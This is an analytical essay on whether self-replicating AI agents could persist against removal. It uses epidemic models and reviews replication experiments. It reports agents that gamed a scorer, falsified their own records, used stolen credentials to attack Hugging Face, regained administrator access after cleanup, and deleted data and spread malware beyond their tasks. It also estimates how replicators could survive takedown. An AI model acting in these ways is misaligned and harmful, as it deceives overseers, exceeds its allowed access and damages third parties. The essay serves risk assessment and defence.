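The arguments so far have mostly assumed that self-replicating agents are already on millions of machines and cannot be removed. If people could remove every copy within a few months of an outbreak, the agents would rarely be present when a war or pandemic struck, a later misaligned system would inherit almost nothing, and selection would have little time to act on them. The view that the agents would remain a nuisance also depends on removal, because it assumes that defenders can at least shut copies down fast enough to limit the damage.

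*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for persistence as an inequality:

*λ*<sub>spawn</sub> > *λ*<sub>takedown</sub>

The left side is the rate at which new working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which people shut copies down. The lineage can survive the loss of thousands of copies every day, as long as even more new ones replace them. The number of available machines is also needed to estimate how large the population would become and how much faster defenders would have to work to eradicate it.

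### A model of spread and removal

Epidemiologists have a standard equation for diseases that people can catch again after they recover. It suits hijacked devices that somebody cleans without fixing the weakness that let the agent in:

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *gI*

Here *I* is the number of machines running a copy, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast that number changes. *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, including those that the agents already occupy. Each copy takes over *b* new machines a day while nearly all the vulnerable ones are free, and fewer as they fill up. Defenders remove a share *g* of the running copies each day. (The letters *g* and *N* meant other things in the earlier toy model, which had no limit on the number of machines.)

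Early in an outbreak almost every vulnerable machine is free, so the population grows at a rate of *b* − *g*. Suppose that it doubles every three days, in line with Anthropic's expectation of a doubling time of days, and that a copy lasts ten days on average before somebody removes it. Then *g* is 0.1 per day, *b* − *g* is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23, and *b* is about 0.33. Growth stops when new copies only just replace the lost ones, at

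*I* = *N*(1 − *g*/*b*)

which is about 70 percent of the vulnerable machines. To eradicate the agents, defenders would have to raise *g* above *b*, so that copies lasted less than about three days on average.

If defenders halved the average life of a copy from ten days to five, the agents' share of the vulnerable machines would fall only from 70 percent to 40 percent. But faster removal adds little to the daily work. With three million vulnerable machines, defenders who remove copies after ten days clean about 210,000 machines a day indefinitely. As they speed up removal, the daily number peaks at about 250,000 and then falls, because fewer copies are left to remove. If each cleanup cost the same, eradicating the agents would be much cheaper than keeping them at 70 percent. In practice, the last copies are probably the most expensive to find, and a single missed copy that doubled every three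 days would grow to a million in about two months.

An average removal rate can also be misleading. Suppose that owners clean 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within two days of infection, while the other 10 percent stay infected for a year. The average removal rate is then 0.45 per day, well above *b*, but the agents survive on the neglected machines. Even if only a tenth of their attempts reach those machines, each copy there makes about twelve others before anyone removes it. Many households would never notice an intruder. A typical business takes roughly ten days, according to a figure from the security company Mandiant cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

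### Patching

Patching reduces *N* instead of raising *g*. If a patch protects half of the vulnerable machines, the agents have half as many copies, but defenders still have to remove copies within three days to eradicate the agents. This assumes that agents find the remaining vulnerable machines as easily as before. If they instead try machines at random, half as many attempts succeed, so *b* halves as well. Patching about 70 percent of the machines would then wipe out the agents, just as vaccination can end an epidemic before everybody is immune.

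A slow replicator is probably closer to the first case, because an agent that takes a day or two to set up a copy but only minutes to find the next target loses little time when targets become scarcer. Patching alone may therefore work less well against such agents than it did against fast worms that tried addresses at random.

The most effective approach is to fix the weakness whenever someone cleans a machine. Each cleanup then lowers *N* permanently, and in the example above the outbreak would die out within about six months. This could fail if shops kept selling new vulnerable devices or if the agents learned to break into devices that had been safe. According to its makers, the Toronto worm could use weaknesses within hours of their disclosure. For an agent like that, *N* would rise with every disclosure and fall only as people installed the patch.

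### The experiments on replication

Researchers have measured several of the steps that determine *b*, but they have hardly measured *g*, because nobody in these experiments tried to remove the copies.

The usual baseline is RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. They divided replication into obtaining resources and a model's weights, setting up copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. They gave five leading models 86 tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. In results for seven models, AISI found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. It also cautioned that a model might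 pass every separate task and still fail to complete the whole sequence.

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether an agent given the name of a server could break in, install a language model there and get it to answer requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6 percent). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent). OpenAI's models improved from 0 of 47 to 12 of 36 over a similar period. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs. Claude installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Its success rates therefore measure how well it could break in and set up a model.

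The Qwen models did copy their own weights. In one run, a single instruction to a 27-billion-parameter model started a chain of copies from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, which the researchers stopped after 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy usually took 30 to 60 minutes. If each attempt took an hour and only 6 percent succeeded, a copy that lasted ten days would still make about 14 others, as long as it never ran out of targets.

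But the targets were unusual because each server had one easily exploited weakness that the researchers had planted, no defenses, and a graphics chip powerful enough to run the model. Palisade's researchers think that finding servers like these on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. In the epidemic model, these agents would have a high *b* but a very small *N*.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested the Toronto worm on a more varied network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. Fewer than half of its individual break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies tried again where one had failed. The worm took about five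 days to reach half of the network.

Guan and colleagues helped the worm in several ways. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nothing separated one part of the network from another. The worm also had ready-made tools for installing itself, and it did so on 88 percent of the machines it had broken into. In the main experiment, its copies shared a pool of graphics chips that the researchers supplied. In a separate test on captured machines with a suitable chip, the worm set up its own model in 69 percent of 32 attempts. But the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

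The worm's final share of the network, 62 percent, is close to the 70 percent in the epidemic example, but for a different reason. Nobody was removing copies, and the remaining machines were ones the worm had failed to infect. The number of infected machines also rose in roughly a straight line at first instead of doubling at regular intervals, so we can't use it to estimate a growth rate for a much larger network.

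Zhou and Freeman's study, which Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, used the kind of hardware on which agents might last longest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account. In the main replication test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread across eight virtual Android devices running in Google's cloud. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the study could complete the replication sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

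Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success" because of the open ports that Shwartz Ziv criticized. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was far too large to run on the devices, so it stayed on its own server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each target. The installed model probably could not have continued the spread alone. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Anthropic acknowledges it has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading by itself among real consumer devices.

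The study does support a rough limit on *b*. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of cheap TV boxes, a model with nine billion parameters would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a working model on a new device, and one with 26 billion would need 71 to 150 hours. An agent that did nothing else and never failed could therefore make a copy every one to two days with the smaller model, and every three to six with the larger. If copies lasted ten days, each one running the larger model could make between 1.6 and 3.4 more before it was removed, and failed attempts could easily bring that below one. Tom's Hardware suggests that ordinary code could handle the routine steps and leave the model to handle unexpected problems, which would make copying much faster.

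### Outside the laboratory

By the end of October 2026, there seems to have been no confirmed case of a self-replicating agent spreading outside a laboratory. According to Landymore, O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticized Palisade's test conditions, said in May that he knew of nobody who had done this in the wild with a model running on the captured machines. The Toronto worm never left its isolated network. On October 31, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated the threat as a future one, and as less novel than it seems.

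The closest real incident is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes how the agents used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The attack is good evidence that agents can break into a real company that did not plant weaknesses for them. It is much weaker evidence about persistence, because the agents were looking for a test's answers, not somewhere to keep running.

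A few quiet agents could escape notice for a long time, but millions probably could not. Most owners of the devices Kimwolf ran on knew nothing about it, yet its traffic briefly put it above Google on a chart of top websites, according to Cybernews.

### How much two million devices could compute

Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, so it gives an idea of what agents might have to work with. Zhou and Freeman connected 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. Two million such devices would make about 133,000 groups of 15, with a combined output of

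133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

Anthropic estimates that the whole botnet has about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a kind of Nvidia chip common in AI data centers. Two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to Palisade's paper, so anyone could rent the same computing power for $100 to $160 an hour. The largest AI data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips at least as powerful.

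The estimate could be too high or too low. The 15 boxes were on one local network, and groups spread across different homes would be slower. But real agents might find some gaming computers, which are much faster than TV boxes. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take one agent about 6,300 years, even at the quickest setup speed. Split among 133,000 agents, that work would take 17 days. The objection matters more at the beginning, when few agents share the work.

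Each group would run slowly, producing about 34,000 tokens a day, or some 25,000 words, including any reasoning before it acted. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If an agent on TV boxes needed 300 calls of 500 tokens each, one target would take it about four and a half days, which would give defenders of a well-run network plenty of time to notice the attack.

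Work that divides into many small, separate pieces suits these agents better. If a scam message of 200 words took about 270 tokens, the whole population could write 17 million a day. That would be a serious nuisance, but a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of emails sent daily. Combining the agents' computing power into one very capable system would be harder. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so at least 250 boxes with four gigabytes of memory each would have to hold pieces of it and exchange data over home internet connections for every token.

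Breaking into five data center servers, which often hold eight H100s each, would give the agents as much computing power as the two million TV boxes. However, the servers' owners pay a lot for them and would probably notice if somebody else were using them. People are therefore likely to remove the agents soonest from the machines that would make them most capable. Agents on neglected devices could last for years, but for now they would be too slow to do much beyond fraud, spam and simple attacks.

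### Points of control

An API-based replicator can use much better hardware because someone else provides it, but this dependence also gives other people more ways to stop it. The table compares the two kinds.

| Who could act | API-based replicator | Weight-based replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | Can refuse to serve the agent | Has no control once the agent has its own copy |
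| Company renting out servers | Can close the agent's account | Can act only if the agent uses its servers |
| Payment companies | Can block ordinary payments, but not all cryptocurrency | Have little effect, since stolen hardware is free to the agent |
| Internet providers | Can disconnect infected customers, but the agent's traffic looks like normal use of an AI service | Can disconnect infected customers, and may notice large transfers of weights |
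| Device makers and owners | Can help only if the agent is on their devices | Can patch, reset or replace the device |

An API-based replicator that pays for its own access, unlike one running on stolen machines, must also earn enough to cover its costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* writes this as E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>op</sub>, where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and *C*<sub>op</sub> is its operating cost over that period. The paper mentions a model that can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price an agent needs about $240 to last ten days, and more to start new copies. In a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent to a professional standard. Newer agents presumably do better, and crime may pay better than freelancing, but any such agent that runs out of money stops without anybody having to find it, which adds to *g* in the epidemic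 model.

Controlling agents through hosting companies works best when there are few companies. If an agent tried 20 companies, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of rejecting it, the agent would have a 64 percent chance of being accepted by at least one. Companies could do much better by sharing information about the agents they catch, but many companies can host open-weight models, and some of them will be careless.

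Weight-based replicators depend on open-weight models too, but preventing the release of better ones would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. It would also take tools away from defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack on its systems after the safeguards on leading American models hindered that work. The same model later spread across all eight devices in Anthropic's test.

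Internet providers may be the most useful allies against weight-based replicators, because they can disconnect a household that has never heard of the problem. iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that isolating infected networks cleared 92 percent of the Mirai botnet in 14 days. The figure probably covers only the customers whom a provider quarantined. It corresponds to a removal rate of about 18 percent a day, or an average life of five and a half days. In the epidemic example, this rate would be too slow to eradicate the agents and would leave them on about 45 percent of vulnerable machines. The real effect could be larger, because quarantine also stops a device from infecting others while it waits for cleaning, and owners who fix the weakness reduce *N*. An agent that survives a restart would be harder to clean up than Mirai, which a restart removes.

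Manufacturers can make future devices harder to infect. iXBT notes that Britain already bans default passwords on smart devices, but adds that the researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures. A ban also doesn't protect the devices already in people's homes. Owners will eventually replace those, and how soon they do may matter more than the quality of the patches.

### A large gap, or "here to stay"

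Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found a large gap between what AI systems could do and what robust persistence would require. By October, Anthropic was advising people to make their systems harder to infect and to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the review described the systems that existed before the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments, while Anthropic was looking ahead to smaller models that can do what GLM-5.2 does now.

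Experiments have shown much more progress on copying than on persistence, which was already among the weakest areas in RepliBench. Within about a year, researchers went from testing the parts of self-replication separately to watching a model copy itself across three continents. Nobody has published an experiment in which agents had to sustain a population for months while competent defenders tried to remove it. The lack of a central switch makes removal harder, but in the epidemic model defenders can still succeed if they are fast enough everywhere.

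It seems fairly likely that weight-based replicators will be able to establish themselves on neglected devices once small models improve, but much less likely that they could survive a determined worldwide effort to remove them. Replacing all two million devices in a botnet the size of Kimwolf, at $55 each, would cost about $110 million, less than a sixth of Banks's estimate of what NotPetya cost Maersk. It would be harder to find the owners, persuade them to give up a working TV box, and stop shops from selling them another insecure one. If self-replicating agents caused much more harm than Conficker's last million machines did, governments would have a strong reason to pay. The effort would fail only if the agents could move to new kinds of device faster than people secured or replaced the old ones, and no experiment has yet tested whether they could.

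## Whether harm on an existential scale needs intent

The argument that only agents with strategic intent could cause an existential catastrophe rests on people's ability to keep trying. If a first worldwide effort to remove the agents failed, people could learn from it and try again, and they could keep trying to rebuild after a disaster. Extinction or permanent collapse would require every attempt to recover to fail, for as long as anyone was left to make one. Bad luck, or agents that were merely hard to remove, might defeat the first few attempts. But people change their methods, and only something trying to stop them would keep changing its own methods to defeat every later attempt.

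Nobody seems to have made this argument about self-replicating agents in particular, but a review of the evidence on loss of control relies on its central idea. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) limit *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* to AI systems that seek power, partly because they think people would find it much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is only erratic.

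### Repeated attempts to recover

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The chance that people never recover is then

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)…

with one factor for every attempt they ever make. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that a hundred in a row all fail is only 0.6 percent. Permanent failure is likely only if the chance of success falls quickly from one attempt to the next. An enemy could make it fall by killing the organizers or seizing their equipment each time. If the chance started at 5 percent and halved after every failure, people would have about a 90 percent chance of never recovering.

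The argument does not cover a disaster that kills everyone at once, because no one would survive to attempt a response. An asteroid could cause such a disaster without any intent. But agents that run on routers and carry out scams have no comparable means of doing so. They might help a terrorist or a later misaligned system cause one, but the intent would then be that of the terrorist or the other system.

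### Harm that nobody aims at

The argument's last step is the weak one, because the chance of success can fall without anyone intending it. If each failure lowered that chance by only a tenth of its current value, again starting from 5 percent, people would still have about a 60 percent chance of never recovering.

Soil erosion, invasive species and disease can all cause lasting harm without intent. Iceland's settlers cut down most of the island's birch woods, and wind and water carried off the exposed soil, leaving less for later attempts to grow trees. Iceland founded a soil conservation service in 1907 and is still fighting erosion. The brown tree snake, an invasive species that reached Guam around 1950, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds and has survived decades of traps and poisoned bait. The World Health Organization began a much larger effort to eradicate malaria in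 1955 but gave up that goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT and the parasite to the main drug.

Researchers who study AI agents don't seem to have used these comparisons, which are weaker evidence than they first appear. Iceland never got most of its woods back, but it became one of the richest countries in the world. The campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide failed, but many countries eliminated the disease, and Africa's population has grown about sixfold since 1955. A process without aims can persist despite people's attempts to remove it and still leave them free to succeed at most other things, whereas an enemy would try to stop them from succeeding at those too.

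The chytrid fungus is a more worrying comparison. It has spread around the world, partly through trade in live animals, and has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction without any intent. The amphibians could respond only by evolving, but people noticed the losses and moved some of the most threatened species into protected tanks. Permanent loss therefore requires damage that keeps outpacing the response, but it does not strictly require intent. Such damage is much less likely to happen by accident when the victims can plan.

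### Three kinds of goal

People discussing whether AI agents would "resist" removal often conflate three kinds of goal. An agent may aim to harm people or keep them from regaining control, which would usually involve strategic intent. It may have a local goal, such as finishing a job or paying for its server, and resist whatever gets in the way. Or it may have no goal beyond making copies. In each case, defenders might clean a computer and find it infected again the next day. The three kinds of agent should behave differently when defenders try harder to remove them.

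| What defenders do | Agent that aims to harm people | Agent with a local goal | Agent that only copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete its copies | Hides, and attacks the people doing the deleting | Works around them if it still needs those machines | Keeps copying wherever it can |
| Make its goal unreachable | Looks for another way to do harm | Tries other routes, then may wait or give up | Dies out once removal is faster than copying |
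| Leave it alone | Uses the time to prepare | Has nothing to resist | Spreads faster |
| Build a separate, clean network | Tries to get in because people depend on it | Ignores it unless the job requires it | Enters only if it happens to find a way |

Agents with local goals are the hardest to judge. Uuk and colleagues describe the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents pursuing almost any goal will tend to acquire resources, preserve themselves and resist interference. If that is right, a capable agent with a local goal could behave much like an enemy toward anyone in its way. But it would have little reason to pursue anyone else, and a group rebuilding a power grid on another continent would usually not be in its way. Several incidents in 2026 involved agents with local goals and provide some evidence of how they behave.

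### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and wrote the main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

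Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that set. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and it posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work, set up mailboxes, and made rules for vetoing or pausing risky steps.

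Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the tasks' secret answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received perfect scores. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part in all.

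Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. Roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Neither explanation involves a plan against Hugging Face or people in general. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

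The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it should not have had. The agents also tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the falsified records could still have misled human investigators.

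Many agents helped the group to their own disadvantage. Some that were near the end of their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which does not look like a selfish drive to survive. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate came from training with an official collaboration tool. Hundreds of agents with no apparent interest in power over people coordinated for several days, so a lack of strategic intent is a poor reason to expect agents to act separately.

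Coordination may also broaden what agents try to do. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that rogue swarms may tend to have ambitious goals, and the July attack suggests one reason. The agents had hundreds of different tasks and little in common except a use for general-purpose tools, so they put much of their effort into things that would help everyone, such as credentials and internet access. Sixty-six of the 100 agents in the sample showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. To an outside observer, collecting these looks a lot like seeking power.

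An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it assigned to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although it may have been running out of budget. An agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest.

These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The researchers could not run the main model themselves, and they did not examine whether the agents they studied would have done worse things under other circumstances.

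### What the containment shows about recovery

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the time it locked the agents out on July 13, most of them had already stopped, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Among those still running, one decided that the service must be overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another told the others that its credentials no longer worked and that this line of attack was closed. But agents also returned to attacking OpenAI's own software store that day and gained administrator access. One would expect agents with local goals to wait, give up or try another route.

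OpenAI had more trouble recovering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board. In late June an alert led security staff to the agents' activity, but the staff on call said the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and switched to a clean copy, a change that erased the old messages. It resumed the tests on July 7.

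The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI notes that they had been trained while agents were using an earlier one, so they probably kept the habit even though the old messages were gone. On July 19, agents running a different model found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Within two weeks, agents had undone much of the early July clean-up, apparently without aiming to defeat the defenders. This is the best evidence so far that unintended harm can continue after people try to recover from it.

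OpenAI changed its approach after an alert on July 19. It stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and cut off much of their network access. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work on that family of models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one remaining version. Shutting down the models took ten days, and it worked after blocking particular weaknesses had failed.

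### Anthropic's incidents and a turf war

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, but still found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination and no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was judging its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

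Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with changed evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident once it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. An agent with a local goal may therefore stop when evidence shows that it is doing harm, but nobody could rely on this.

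An experiment that Anthropic published in August shows how a local goal can lead to conflict between AI agents. It was one of eight that put several Claude agents in a shared environment, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). Three copies of the same model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Anthropic, as quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, wrote that the result was consistently a "multiagent turf war". Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and sabotaged them with increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) attributes the conflict to incompatible instructions and a lack of strict controls.

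None of these agents had instructions to hurt anyone. But a person cleaning an infected computer would also be in an agent's way, and the agent might respond as these agents did to their rivals. Agents that sabotage one another also do some of the defenders' work, which is reassuring. The July agents had a common obstacle and mostly cooperated, while the August agents had incompatible jobs and fought. Agents on hijacked devices would face both situations, because they would compete for machines but could all use the same tricks.

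### How an unowned population would differ

All of these agents had owners, OpenAI and Anthropic, who could read the transcripts, repair the tests and switch off the models. Nobody could do this for an established population of weight-based replicators on stolen devices, so the measure that worked best in July would not be available. The replicators' runs also would not end when a testing budget ran out.

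Other differences should make an established population less dangerous. The July agents mostly ran on a highly capable model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, without its usual safeguards. OpenAI found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A group of 15 linked TV boxes generating about 34,000 tokens a day would need about a month to write a million, though it could read text faster.

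Trying to remove the agents might make them behave worse. OpenAI found that its models turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working on tasks they could not solve. Agents trying to stay online while defenders keep deleting their copies would face a difficult task that never ends, and they might try increasingly harmful methods without ever forming a plan against people.

### What researchers have observed

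Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and how far the result would apply outside the experiment. The ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. The 2026 incidents happened too late to be included in the review, so the last column is a separate comparison.

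| Property | Rating by Uuk and colleagues | What was seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Agents worked for days without human direction |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Chains of copies in laboratories, but no confirmed spread outside |
| Reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) | Weakly plausible | A main driver of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI |
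| Goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that worked in training) | Weakly plausible | Collaboration carried over to tests that forbade it, though the cause is uncertain |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Some agents risked ending their own runs to help others |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Agents falsified records to fool a scorer |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Claude models misjudged whether their targets were real or permitted |
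| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Agents pressed one another to take risks |

The rating for replication is low because the only two studies of it reached opposite conclusions. Both appeared in 2025. None of the 19 studies tested models newer than mid-2025, so the later experiments by Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic would probably raise the rating. No study received the top mark for how well its findings apply to the real world. The incidents are more realistic, but they were accidents rather than controlled experiments. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

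A population of agents without strategic intent would need agency and replication far more than deception or situational awareness. Both are fairly well supported by evidence, at least in laboratories. They explain how agents could spread and keep running, but not how agents would defeat repeated attempts at recovery. The review doesn't cover loss of control without power-seeking. None of the 2026 incidents involved agents that withstood determined removal for months, went after people who were not in their way, or became harder to stop with each new response.

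### Global, sustained and faster than adaptation

A population of AI agents without strategic intent could cause an existential catastrophe only if its side effects were global, because otherwise unaffected regions could help the rest recover. The effects would also have to last as long as people kept trying to recover, and worsen faster than people adapted, so that each attempt was less likely to succeed than the last.

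The first two conditions have some support. Malware already reaches most of the world, and Conficker lasted for years after its operators abandoned it, although neither fact shows that the harm would be severe everywhere or for long. The third condition has the least support. Malaria was widespread and lasting, but people developed new drugs and bed nets when the old methods failed. OpenAI's agents stayed ahead of their defenders for about two weeks in July, until the company shut down the models instead of blocking individual weaknesses. There seems to be no case in which recovering from software, with or without a goal, became harder with each attempt.
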